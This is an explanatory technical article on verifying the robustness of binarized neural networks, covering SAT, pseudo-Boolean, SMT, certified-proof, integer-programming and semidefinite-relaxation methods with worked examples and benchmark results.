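Suppose the solver guesses that x₁ is true. Propagation makes x₂ and x₃ false, which violates (x₂ or x₃). Since x₁ was the only guess, the solver learns the clause "not x₁". With x₁ false, x₂ and x₃ both have to be true, which violates the last clause. This contradiction doesn't depend on any guess, so the clauses can't all be satisfied and no single flip causes an error. The solver never had to consider h₂, because h₁ is stable on this perturbation set.

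A learned clause with m literals rules out a fraction 1/2ᵐ of all assignments, so short clauses are especially useful. Narodytska and colleagues look for them by splitting the formula in two. The first part covers the perturbation set and the first hidden layer, and the second covers the rest of the network and the error. The solver finds a possible set of first-layer outputs and uses the second part to check whether they can lead to an error. If they can't, the solver extracts a subset of those outputs that already rules out an error and adds a clause forbidding that subset.

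With one flip allowed, for example, the solver might start with h₁ and h₂ both true. A true h₁ is enough to rule out an error, so the solver then requires h₁ to be false. No permitted input satisfies this, which completes the proof. With two flips allowed, the solver might next find the input (−1, 1, −1), where h₁ is false and h₂ is true. It then requires h₂ to be false as well, which leaves only the counterexample (−1, −1, 1).

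Narodytska and colleagues compared both searches on 200 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The networks first convert each grey-scale pixel to ±1, which makes the search easier and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the adversary could change each MNIST pixel by one brightness level, the plain search reached an answer for 180 of the 200 images, the split search for 171, and an integer-programming solver for 130. When the split search reached an answer, it was faster, averaging 34 seconds against 77 for the plain search.

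Robustness to larger perturbations was harder to check on a variant of MNIST with photographs behind the digits. With changes of one brightness level, the split search settled 191 images and proved 138 of them robust. With changes of up to three levels, it settled 119 and proved 21 of them robust, leaving 81 images undecided.

### Solvers that count directly

The clauses of a sequential counter spread one simple count over thousands of variables. Pseudo-Boolean solvers avoid this because they accept inequalities with whole-number coefficients. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, and c for the number of true literals, two inequalities describe a neuron:

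k·h ≤ c ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1)·h

If h is 1, c must be between k and n, and if h is 0, c must be between 0 and k − 1. For the small network with one flip, the adversary's limit gives c ≥ 2 for the literals of h₁, and h₁ = 0 gives c ≤ 1. Together these bounds imply 2 ≤ 1, a contradiction the solver finds without guessing.

Jia and Rinard instead extended a SAT solver, MiniSat, so that it can store a neuron as a single constraint. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps running counts of the true and false literals in each constraint and propagates with two rules. They state the rules for "at most" constraints. For "at least k of n" the rules are:

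- Operand-inferring goes from the output to the inputs. If h is true and n − k literals are already false, all the others must be true. If h is false and k − 1 literals are already true, all the others must be false.
- Target-inferring goes from the inputs to the output. Once k literals are true, h must be true. Once n − k + 1 literals are false, h must be false.

The rest of the search works as before, because the solver can turn the literals that caused a conflict into an ordinary clause. Take the small network with two flips, where h₁ and h₂ must be false and at least one input must be true. Suppose the solver tries setting x₁ to true. For h₁, one true literal is already the maximum, so x₂ and x₃ must be false. For h₂, "not x₃" must be false, so x₃ must be true. These conflict, so the solver learns "not x₁". Setting x₂ to true leads to the same conflict over x₃, so the solver learns "not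 x₂". Only x₃ can now be true, which both counts allow, and the solver returns (−1, −1, 1).

Counting directly made solving much faster. Jia and Rinard ran four solvers on the same 40 images for one convolutional MNIST network. MiniSatCS averaged 0.66 seconds per image, the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat 34, the general-purpose solver Z3 147, and MiniSat with sequential counters 226. MiniSatCS was the fastest in every comparison, by a factor of 1.35 to more than 5,000 in mean solving time, depending on the network.

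The two rules also explain why the training penalty described earlier made verification so much faster. The penalty lowers b in constraints of the form "at most b literals are true", so the solver can infer the output once only a few literals are set to true. In the earlier MNIST network, it lowered the mean b from 148 to 2.7. If each literal were equally likely to be true or false, the output would be hardest to predict when b is about half the number of inputs.

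### Networks that are only partly binary

Clauses and counts do not suit networks in which some layers compute with real numbers, so Amir and colleagues use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) for these. SMT combines logical search with a solver for a particular kind of mathematics, in this case linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. The team extended Reluplex, the algorithm behind Marabou, to include the sign activation.

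The solver represents each sign activation by two variables, the pre-activation b and the output f. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the sign activations. If some f has the wrong sign for its b, the solver corrects f and repairs any linear constraints that this breaks. If repeated repairs fail, it splits the problem into two cases, b ≥ 0 with f = 1 and b < 0 with f = −1. In each case the sign activation is a pair of linear constraints. Splitting on every neuron would guarantee an answer, but could require solving exponentially many linear programs.

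Linear programming can't handle the strict inequality b < 0, so the solver uses b ≤ −δ, where δ is a small positive constant. The method is sound and complete only if δ is small enough. Suppose the small network takes real inputs and the adversary may change each by up to 1.001. The input (−0.001, −0.001, 0) makes both pre-activations −0.002, which causes an error. No permitted input makes both −0.01 or less, so with δ = 0.01 the solver would wrongly report that the network is robust. If every pre-activation is an integer, any positive δ up to 1 is safe.

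Bounds reduce the number of splits. If each input of the small network can change by at most 0.5, the first pre-activation is at least 1.5. The solver can therefore fix h₁ at +1, which rules out an error without any split. Amir and colleagues compute tighter bounds with an LP relaxation. If a pre-activation lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they replace the jump from −1 to +1 with the smallest region with straight edges that contains it:

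2b/u − 1 ≤ f ≤ 1 − 2b/l, and −1 ≤ f ≤ 1

In one example, the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of −2. The relaxation gives −8/9, which rules out −2 and leaves 0 and 2 as the only possible outputs.

When choosing which neuron to split on, Amir and colleagues favour early layers and neurons whose pre-activation range is nearly balanced around zero. Splitting a range from −10 to 10 gives two cases of similar difficulty, but with a range from −10 to 1, one case takes nearly all the solving effort.

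They tested the method on an MNIST network with six small blocks of 10 or 50 neurons and an accuracy of 90%. With eight processor cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, their tool settled 458 of 500 queries, compared with 218 using Marabou's usual splitting strategy. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and half of the queries let each pixel change by 1 or more, which allowed the adversary to choose any image. The total of 458 is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool handles small perturbations. The tool settled slightly more queries when either the LP relaxation or a faster method of computing bounds was switched off.

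The second test used an XNOR-Net, a design that combines binary convolutions with other kinds of layers. The network had two convolutional layers, with three and two filters, and correctly classified 71% of a set of clothing images. The tool settled 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. Amir and colleagues believed this was the first formal verification of such a network, and the earlier SAT translations could not readily have handled it.

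### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but when a solver reports that there is none, the user has to trust a complicated, highly optimized program. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. Developers of SAT solvers address this by having the solver write out a proof, which a much simpler program then checks. MiniSatCS can't do this because the standard proof formats can't express its counting rules.

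Yang and colleagues built both halves of such a system. The first is a solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which adds native counting constraints to the existing solver CryptoMiniSat. Each neuron takes one line in the input file, which lists its literals, threshold k and output. For each neuron, the solver tracks how many literals are true and how many are unassigned. When the output must be true, all the unassigned literals must be true if the two counts add up to exactly k, and there is a conflict if they add up to less than k.

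CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses the same inference rules as MiniSatCS but learns shorter clauses. Suppose a neuron with k = 2 must output false, but three of its literals are already true. MiniSatCS includes all three in the conflict clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only two, which are enough to explain the conflict. On a set of 960 robustness queries, with proof writing switched off, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved every query, with CryptoMiniSat-BNN taking at most 75 seconds and MiniSatCS at most 309 seconds. CryptoMiniSat-BNN also handles XOR constraints, which are needed for certified counting of errors.

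A conventional proof is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction. To check a new clause, a program assumes that all its literals are false, propagates through the earlier clauses, and accepts the clause if this leads to a conflict. Yang and colleagues add another kind of step, which derives a clause directly from a neuron's count. For the small network with one flip, a proof of this kind has eight steps:

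| Step | Derived clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not x₁ or not x₂ | count for h₁, with h₁ false |
| 2 | not x₁ or not x₃ | count for h₁, with h₁ false |
| 3 | x₂ or x₃ | at most one flip |
| 4 | not x₁ | steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | x₁ or x₂ | at most one flip |
| 6 | x₁ or x₃ | at most one flip |
| 7 | not x₂ or not x₃ | count for h₁, with h₁ false |
| 8 | contradiction | steps 4, 5, 6 and 7 |

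To check step 1, the program assumes that x₁ and x₂ are both true. Two of the three literals of h₁ are then true, so h₁ must be true, which contradicts the requirement that it be false. With sequential counters, the proof would have to derive the same clause through the auxiliary variables.

The solver records only the steps that it uses to explain conflicts, so the proof omits most of the search. A second program fills in details such as which earlier clauses each step depends on. A checker called cake_xlrup-BNN then does the final check. Yang and colleagues proved this checker correct down to its machine code, so a mistake in the solver or the intermediate program can make a proof fail, but it can't make the checker accept a false one. A small drawback is that the solver has to switch off some simplifications, such as replacing one variable in a neuron's constraint with an equivalent one,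 because the proof format can't record them.

A checked proof establishes only that the formula has no solution, so the translation from network to formula must also be correct. That translation is much simpler with one line per neuron than with millions of clauses.

During development, the checker exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output must be false, the solver rewrites its constraint in terms of negated literals. For h₁, "fewer than two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true" becomes "at least two of 'not x₁', 'not x₂' and 'not x₃' are true". The solver negated the literals but did not update the records that determine how each new value changes the counts. If x₁ became true, for instance, the solver could add one to the count of true literals even though "not x₁" was now false. Wrong counts lead to wrong inferences, which can make a solver report that a network is robust when it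 isn't. Yang and colleagues found the bug by running benchmarks through the certification system, and they fixed it. They say it was hard to find by conventional testing.

The main comparison used the 125 queries, out of 960, that have no counterexample, and each tool had 500 seconds per query. One competing system translated the network into clauses, and the other used pseudo-Boolean inequalities.

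| Solver and checker | Form of the constraints | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | pseudo-Boolean | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN | native counts | 125 | 124 |

The clause-based system was limited by its solver, while the pseudo-Boolean system solved nearly all queries but could check only about half of its proofs in time. Solving and checking with native counts was 9 times faster than with clauses and 18 times faster than with pseudo-Boolean inequalities, with each comparison limited to queries that both systems completed.

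These results come from small networks in a 2019 benchmark. The benchmark's other 835 queries, 87% of the total, all have counterexamples. Yang and colleagues describe the BNNs that existing combinatorial methods can handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. They leave certifying large binarized vision and language models to future work.

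## How does integer programming search for the worst perturbation?

An integer program minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. BNN verification fits this form because the score margin is a linear expression in the last hidden layer's outputs, and each hidden output has only two possible values. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) used this method to verify MNIST classifiers and an aircraft collision avoidance controller. They compared the method's running time with that of verifiers for full-precision networks, and suggested that the time saved might justify the difficulty of training a BNN.

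### Two inequalities for each neuron

The sign activation is not linear, so it needs a different description. Suppose a neuron with output h has a pre-activation r = w·x + b that always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The expression (1 + h)/2 equals 1 when h = +1 and 0 when h = −1, while (1 − h)/2 does the reverse. Two inequalities then link r and h:

l(1 − h)/2 ≤ r ≤ u(1 + h)/2

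With h = +1 the inequalities become 0 ≤ r ≤ u, and with h = −1 they become l ≤ r ≤ 0. In each case one inequality enforces the correct sign of r and the other is a bound that holds anyway. This is the big-M form, where M is a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant.

At r = 0 these inequalities allow both outputs, so a solver could return a false counterexample. Rounding removes the ambiguity. Let p be the smallest value of r that is zero or more, and m the largest negative one:

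l(1 − h)/2 + p(1 + h)/2 ≤ r ≤ u(1 + h)/2 + m(1 − h)/2

If every input is ±1 and no weight is 0, the possible values of r are 2 apart, so p − m = 2. The rounded inequalities are then the same pair that pseudo-Boolean solvers use, but written with sums instead of counts. In the first layer of a grey-scale network, the possible values are much closer together, so rounding tightens the inequalities very little.

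An integer-programming solver starts with the LP relaxation, in which every ±1 variable may take any value between −1 and +1. Rearranging the right-hand inequality of the unrounded form gives

h ≥ 2r/u − 1,

and the left-hand one gives h ≤ 1 − 2r/l. Together with −1 ≤ h ≤ 1, these are the bounds Amir and colleagues use in their SMT solver. They describe the convex hull of the sign activation's graph, which is the smallest region that contains the graph and every straight line between two of its points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for any bounded activation function on a given range, this hull is the best convex relaxation. Rounding can still improve on it because it uses the gaps between the possible values of r.

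### The small network with one flip

Both pre-activations of the small network lie between −3 and 3 and are never zero, so the unrounded form is already exact for ±1 inputs. Its lower bounds are

h₁ ≥ (2/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1

h₂ ≥ (2/3)(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) − 1.

The clean input has a sum of 3, and a flip lowers the sum by 2, so a limit of one flip means x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. The first bound then gives h₁ ≥ −1/3. For h₂ the relaxation guarantees only h₂ ≥ −1, so

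f = h₁ + h₂ + 1 ≥ −1/3 − 1 + 1 = −1/3.

The relaxation attains this value at the permitted input (1, −1, 1) by setting h₁ to −1/3, although the real neuron outputs +1 there.

With p = 1 and m = −1, the rounded form gives h ≥ (r − 1)/2 for each neuron. This makes h₁ ≥ 0 and raises the bound to f ≥ 0. Since f can only be −1, 1 or 3, the earlier bound and this one both imply f ≥ 1, so the network is robust. A solver that checked only whether the bound was positive would keep searching.

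The solver can find the minimum more quickly by replacing neuron h₁ with the constant +1, since h₁ is stable on this perturbation set. The relaxation then gives a lower bound of f ≥ 1, which matches the true minimum.

### Branch and bound

If the relaxation neither rules out an error nor gives a counterexample, the solver splits the problem. It chooses a ±1 variable that has a fractional value in the LP solution, fixes it to −1 in one subproblem and +1 in another, and solves the relaxation of each. It can discard a subproblem if the bound rules out an error or if no permitted input remains. If every ±1 variable is −1 or +1 in the LP solution, the solution describes a real run of the network, and a negative margin gives a counterexample. Otherwise the solver splits again. The subproblems, called nodes, form a tree.

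Take the adversary from the first section who can change x₁ and x₃ while x₂ stays at 1. With the unrounded inequalities, the relaxation has a minimum of −1 at x = (−1, 1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = −1. Zero is not a permitted value for x₃, so the solver branches on it:

- If x₃ = 1, the first pre-activation is x₁ + 2, which is at least 1. Then h₁ ≥ −1/3 and f ≥ −1/3.
- If x₃ = −1, the second pre-activation is x₁ + 2. Then h₂ ≥ −1/3 and again f ≥ −1/3.

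Both branches rule out f = −1, so solving three linear programs proves that the network is robust. With the rounded inequalities, one linear program is enough. Summing them gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the right side equals x₁ when x₂ = 1, so f ≥ 0 before any branching.

In a large network the relaxation is often much looser. Suppose a neuron has 200 inputs and outputs +1 when at least 100 of them agree with their weights. If 110 agree, the true output is +1, but the rounded big-M inequalities allow any value from −0.78 to +1. They force the output above zero only when at least 150 agree. The LP can therefore give many hidden neurons values near zero, and the next layer's weighted sums then barely constrain its outputs. The bound improves only after the solver has fixed many neurons by branching, and each further level of branching can double the number of nodes.

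### The tightest inequalities for one neuron

The convex hull of r and h uses only the weighted sum of the inputs. A tighter relaxation treats each input separately by taking the convex hull of all the true combinations (x₁, …, xₙ, h), which is the set of all their weighted averages. Han and Gómez (2021) worked out this hull for a sign neuron in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*. Kim and Luedtke extended the result to weights of 0 and nonzero biases.

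Let aⱼ = wⱼxⱼ, which is +1 if input j agrees with its weight and −1 if it does not. For a neuron with n nonzero weights that needs at least k agreements, two inequalities hold for every subset J of those inputs:

Σ (aⱼ − h) ≤ (k − 1)(1 − h)

Σ (aⱼ − h) ≥ −(n − k)(1 + h),

where both sums run over the inputs in J. To check the first, suppose h = −1. At most k − 1 inputs agree, and each of those in J adds 2 to the left-hand side, so the total is at most 2(k − 1). If h = +1, no term on the left is positive and the right-hand side is 0. The second inequality follows in the same way by counting disagreements. If J contains all n inputs, the two inequalities are the rounded big-M form.

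For h₁ in the small network, J = {1, 2} gives h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1. At x = (1, 1, 0), big-M allows the fractional value h₁ = 1/2, while the new inequality forces h₁ = 1, which is correct because x₁ and x₂ already provide the two agreements the neuron needs.

A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, so the full description has exponentially many inequalities, about 10³⁰ of each kind for n = 100. A solver can instead use a cutting-plane method, which starts without these inequalities, solves the relaxation, adds an inequality that the solution violates, and repeats. Finding the most violated inequality of the first kind takes one pass through the inputs, because J should contain exactly those with aⱼ > h.

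The same choice arises for ReLU, the activation function that returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. The exact hull of a ReLU neuron needs either exponentially many constraints or many extra variables, as *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) explains. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proves that the difference between a relaxation based on the weighted sum and one based on all the inputs can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A sign neuron's output lies between −1 and +1, so for a BNN the difference can't exceed 2, but it can be nearly 2. If exactly 100 inputs of the 200-input neuron agree, the big-M form allows an output of −0.98, while the hull forces +1.

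### Why the hull of one neuron may not help

In the small network with one flip, using the exact hull of each neuron leaves the bound at f ≥ 0. The relaxation still allows x = (0, 0, 1) with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −1. For h₁, this point is the average of the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), which give outputs of +1 and −1. For h₂, it is the average of (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), which both give −1. The two neurons therefore rely on averages of different inputs, and the average for h₁ includes an input with two flips.

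A hull of two neurons requires the same average for both. Lubczyk and Neto (2024), in *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming*, describe such hulls for two neurons in the same layer, and also propose a method that uses only selected families of the inequalities. The complete description applies when the number of inputs is even and greater than 2, all weights are nonzero and the biases are zero. The small network has three inputs, so it falls outside these conditions, but an inequality of this kind is easy to find:

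h₁ + h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1

The table in the first section confirms it for all eight inputs. With at most one flip, the right-hand side is at least 0, so f ≥ 1, which is the exact answer. SDP relaxations also use products of variables to link those that an LP treats separately.

Kim and Luedtke report that the neuron-pair inequalities gave a somewhat better LP bound than the single-neuron ones. This seems to have helped only a little in solving verification problems, judging by the wording of a sentence that seems to be missing a "not".

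### One problem for all rival classes

In a ten-class network, the correct class has nine rivals, and the earlier integer-programming methods solved a separate problem for each. Kim and Luedtke combine these into a single problem in which the solver also chooses the rival. A variable zₜ is 1 if the solver chooses rival t and 0 otherwise, and exactly one zₜ must be 1. The objective is the sum over all rivals of zₜ times the margin against rival t.

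This objective multiplies zₜ by the outputs of the last hidden layer, so it isn't linear. Let xᵢ be the output of neuron i written as 0 or 1, and let a new variable vₜᵢ stand for the product zₜxᵢ. Two linear conditions give it the right value:

vₜᵢ ≤ zₜ for every rival t, and Σₜ vₜᵢ = xᵢ.

If the solver chooses rival 3, every other zₜ is 0, so the first condition sets all the other vₜᵢ to 0. The second condition then makes v₃ᵢ equal to xᵢ. With ten classes and 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, this formulation adds 909 variables, but the solver searches one tree instead of nine.

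### Inequalities derived layer by layer

Kim and Luedtke's other improvement uses the perturbation set, which the hulls above don't depend on. Starting from the permitted inputs, their method works out which outputs each layer might produce and passes this information to the next layer. The exact set is too complicated to compute, so the method keeps a larger set that contains it. Khalil and colleagues had earlier solved single-layer integer programs from the last layer back to the first, but their method searches for attacks and can't prove robustness.

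The simplest fact the method can establish about a neuron is that it is stable, meaning that its output is the same for every possible input to its layer. To test whether a neuron always outputs +1, the method finds the smallest weighted sum that these inputs allow. If this sum reaches the threshold, the method fixes the neuron at +1. Similarly, if the largest sum is below the threshold, the method fixes the neuron at −1.

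Simple arithmetic, without an integer-programming solver, can show that some neurons are stable, meaning that no allowed perturbation changes their output. Kim and Luedtke mainly limit the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Because every weight is 1, −1 or 0, a total change of ε can move a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by at most ε. If the sum for the original image is further than ε from the threshold, the neuron is stable. For a neuron in a later layer, the worst case gives each unfixed input whichever value, 1 or −1, moves the sum towards the threshold. Suppose 90 of a neuron's 100 inputs are fixed and contribute 14 to its sum. The other ten can lower the sum to 4 at worst, so with a threshold of 0 the neuron always outputs +1.

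The method then looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that can't have a particular combination of outputs. In the small network with x₂ fixed at 1, h₁ and h₂ can't both be −1, because they would need opposite values of x₃. This gives the inequality

h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.

This inequality implies f ≥ 1 without the branching used above. Such an inequality rules out one of the four combinations of two outputs, as a two-literal clause does in a SAT formula. Unlike Lubczyk and Neto's inequalities, it contains only the two outputs and holds only for the given perturbation set.

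Testing a pair means maximizing or minimizing one neuron's sum while the other has a given output. This is a small integer program about a single layer, with no big-M inequalities. But there are many candidates. A layer with 100 unfixed neurons has 4,950 pairs and four combinations for each, or 19,800 tests. Kim and Luedtke reduce the work in several ways:

- The method stores layer outputs that it has already found and skips any candidate that one of them violates.
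- It first tests the candidates that most of the stored outputs suggest are likely to hold.
- It stops working on a layer after 100 failed tests in a row.

The full procedure has two phases. It first fixes stable neurons throughout the network and solves the main problem only at the root of the branch-and-bound tree. If the result is inconclusive, it generates two-variable inequalities, uses them to look for more stable neurons in later layers, and then runs branch and bound. In their experiments, Kim and Luedtke skipped two-variable inequalities in the first hidden layer. In dense networks, a single perturbation can usually push any two unfixed first-layer neurons to their extremes together, so few such inequalities hold there.

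### What the improvements achieved

Kim and Luedtke trained nine BNNs on MNIST, each with two to four hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons per layer. They used ten test images, one of each digit. Gurobi, a commercial solver, ran on a desktop computer with a limit of one hour per query. The method that solves a separate problem for each rival had 400 seconds per problem, and generating extra inequalities could take at most 45 minutes of the hour.

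For each image and method, a six-step search looked for the largest total change at which the method could prove robustness. The search started with a limit of 1 and doubled it after each success. After the first failure, it tried values between the largest limit that had succeeded and the smallest that had failed. A total change of 1 can turn one black pixel white or change 255 pixels by one brightness level each.

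The table gives the average largest total change for five of the nine networks. The columns after the third use the single problem for all rivals.

| Hidden layers | Test error | Separate problems | Single problem | With single-neuron hulls | With stable neurons fixed | With two-variable inequalities as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.53% | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 4.19% | 1.60 | 5.45 | 5.32 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
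| 200, 100, 100 | 5.08% | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 3.46% | 2.51 | 3.89 | 3.78 | 3.99 | 5.28 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.32% | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

An attempt can fail because the network makes an error or because time runs out, so these figures are lower bounds on robustness. On the smallest network, all five methods reached the same value and solving the single problem never hit the time limit, so the network rather than the solver limited the result. On the largest network, the best method verified robustness to a total change six times as large as solving separate problems did.

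Combining the rivals made verification 3 to 7 times faster on average, depending on the network. Kim and Luedtke then compared the four versions of the single problem on the 445 queries their searches had in common. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long runs.

| | Single problem | With single-neuron hulls | With stable neurons fixed | With two-variable inequalities as well |
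|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 376 | 370 | 388 | 431 |
| Average time (seconds) | 212 | 259 | 41 | 26 |
| Average number of nodes | 9,228 | 9,501 | 78 | 7 |

Finding the exact minimum margin, and not only its sign, was harder. The best version did so for 406 of the queries.

The trees are much smaller because the relaxations are tighter. Kim and Luedtke measured the gap between the relaxation's bound and the worst margin the solver had found, as a percentage of the largest error that any combination of last-layer outputs could produce. The percentage can exceed 100 when the network is robust, because the gap then includes the part on the correct side of zero. For the basic single problem, the average gap ranged from 116% on the smallest network to 180% on the largest. Fixing stable neurons and adding two-variable inequalities lowered it to between 14% and 32%.

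The single-neuron hulls hardly changed the gap, although Han and Gómez had found that they improved the relaxation. Kim and Luedtke suspected that this was because their inputs were grey-scale. The hull inequalities require two-valued inputs, so they can't be applied to the first layer of a network that takes grey-scale images. To test this, they used six of Han and Gómez's networks, which take black-and-white images and have one or two hidden layers of 32 to 128 neurons. The bounds improved, especially on shallow networks with few flips. The relaxation's average bound on how far a rival class could lead fell from 24.5 to 6.2 on the smallest network with one flip, but only from 45.0 to 43.3 on the largest with five. Verification took longer in every case. For the largest network with two flips, the average time rose from 29 seconds to 1,348, and three of the ten images reached the time limit.

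Integer programming can handle other distances with few changes. A max-norm limit is also linear, and a Euclidean limit adds a quadratic constraint that Gurobi accepts. Kim and Luedtke tried both on the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Under the max-norm, fixing stable neurons did not help by itself. It solved 37 of 49 queries, compared with 38 for the basic single problem, probably because every pixel can change at once, so a limit of ε can shift a first-layer sum by up to 784ε and leaves fewer neurons stable. Two-variable inequalities raised the number solved to 44 and the average verified limit from 0.026 to 0.032, about eight brightness levels per pixel. Under the Euclidean distance, fixing stable neurons alone raised the average verified limit from 0.051 to 0.247, and two-variable inequalities raised it to 0.312.

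## In what respects are polynomial relaxations of these networks exact?

Integer programming describes a neuron with linear inequalities and restricts its output to two values. Polynomial optimization describes it with products of variables and uses semidefinite programming (SDP) to compute a lower bound on the score margin. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues developed this approach for BNNs and believe theirs is the first SDP-based method for verifying them.

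The translation of a BNN into polynomials is exact except where a pre-activation equals zero. A sequence of increasingly large SDP relaxations reaches the true minimum after finitely many steps, but the number of steps needed to guarantee this is far too large for any computer. Splitting the smallest relaxation along the network's layers leaves its bound unchanged, but that bound may be loose.

### The sign activation as two polynomial conditions

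Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and y its output. Two conditions replace the sign activation:

y² = 1 and yz ≥ 0.

The equation restricts y to +1 or −1, and the inequality prevents y and z from having opposite signs. Therefore, y equals the sign of z whenever z is nonzero.

The perturbation set fits the same format. If the adversary may change a coordinate x by at most ε from its clean value x̄, then ε² − (x − x̄)² ≥ 0. For a Euclidean limit, a single inequality subtracts the squared changes of all coordinates from ε². No condition has a degree above two, and none needs the constants l and u of the big-M form. For the small network with at most one flip, the polynomial optimization problem is to minimize h₁ + h₂ + 1 subject to

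x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = h₁² = h₂² = 1,

h₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 0,

h₂(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) ≥ 0,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each of the four permitted inputs allows exactly one pair of hidden outputs, and the minimum is 1, as in the table in the first section.

The exception is z = 0, where yz ≥ 0 holds for both values of y but the network's convention is y = +1. The polynomial problem's solutions therefore include every true run of the network and sometimes a few false ones. Extra solutions can only lower the minimum, so a lower bound for the polynomial problem is also a lower bound for the network, whichever convention a device follows at zero. However, a counterexample found in the polynomial problem may be one of the false runs.

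The polynomial problem fails to prove that the small network is robust if the inputs are real numbers and the adversary may change each by up to 1. The network's smallest margin over this set is 1, so it is robust. But the set includes the input (0, 0, 0), where both pre-activations are zero. The network sets h₁ = h₂ = +1 there and has a margin of 3, while the polynomial problem also allows h₁ = h₂ = −1, which gives a minimum of −1. For any limit below 1, the first pre-activation stays positive, so the polynomial minimum is at least 1 and proves robustness. For these limits, the two minima differ only at exactly 1/3, where the input (2/3, 2/3, 4/3) makes the second pre-activation zero. The polynomial minimum is then 1, while the network's smallest margin is 3.

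If all pre-activations are integers, adding ½ to each bias removes the ambiguity at zero. A sum of 0 becomes ½ and a sum of −1 becomes −½, so no pre-activation is zero and no output changes. If the inputs are continuous, first-layer pre-activations need not be integers, so the same shift could change outputs there. A user can still detect a false counterexample by running the network on it. Below, "the true minimum" means the minimum of the polynomial problem.

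### Sum-of-squares certificates and moments

The polynomial problem is as hard as the original one, so solvers relax it. The minimum of f is the largest number λ for which f − λ is nonnegative at every permitted point. One way to prove this nonnegativity is to find an identity of the form

f − λ = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

Here g₁ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ 0 and so on are the inequality constraints, each σ is a sum of squares of polynomials, and the two sides need to agree only after every y² is replaced by 1. At every permitted point, all terms on the right are nonnegative, so f is at least λ. Such an identity is called a sum-of-squares certificate.

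The relaxation of order d maximizes λ over certificates whose terms all have degree at most 2d. This is a semidefinite program because a polynomial is a sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most d exactly when it equals vᵀGv, where v is the vector of all products of variables up to degree d and G is some symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Raising the order allows more certificates, so the bound never gets worse. Jean-Bernard Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo introduced this hierarchy of relaxations.

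The same relaxation can also be described in terms of averages. If the adversary picks an input at random from some probability distribution, the average of a product of variables, such as x₁h₁, is called a moment. The moments form a matrix with one row and one column for each entry of v. This moment matrix has no negative eigenvalue, because multiplying it on both sides by a vector of coefficients gives the average of a square. The relaxation keeps this condition and similar ones for the constraints, but it does not require the matrix entries to come from an actual distribution. It then minimizes the quantity that would be the average margin if they did.

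An example with three ±1 variables and no other constraints shows what the relaxation can miss. Let

q = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

At least two of the three ±1 variables agree, so q = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is either 3 or −1. The first-order relaxation gives a lower bound of only −3/2, short of the true minimum of −1. This bound follows from (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 3 + 2q ≥ 0. The relaxation reaches it by assigning an average of −1/2 to each of the three products, although no distribution over ±1 values has these averages.

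At second order, the squares may contain products of two variables. Expanding (1 + q)² produces terms such as (x₁x₂)(x₁x₃), which equals x₂x₃ because x₁² = 1. The result is 4 + 4q, so

q + 1 = (1 + q)²/4.

This proves that q ≥ −1, which is the exact minimum.

The rule y² = 1 also limits n variables with values ±1 to 2ⁿ different products. It turns y³ into y and y⁴ into 1, so every product reduces to one in which no variable appears twice. A continuous variable has no such limit, since x, x², x³ and so on are all different.

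The solver's solution is sometimes enough to prove that the bound is exact. *Finite convergence of the Moment-SOS hierarchy under hidden convexity* (2026) gives the standard test, flat truncation. The bound is exact if a moment matrix has the same rank as a smaller moment matrix inside it, which uses only products of lower degree. For a BNN at first order, the smaller matrix is the single entry 1, so the larger one must have rank one, as the moments of a single input do. In the example with q, the first-order matrix has rank 3, so it fails the test. Failing doesn't prove that the bound is loose, because the solver may have returned a mixture of several optimal inputs.

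### Why a finite order always reaches the minimum

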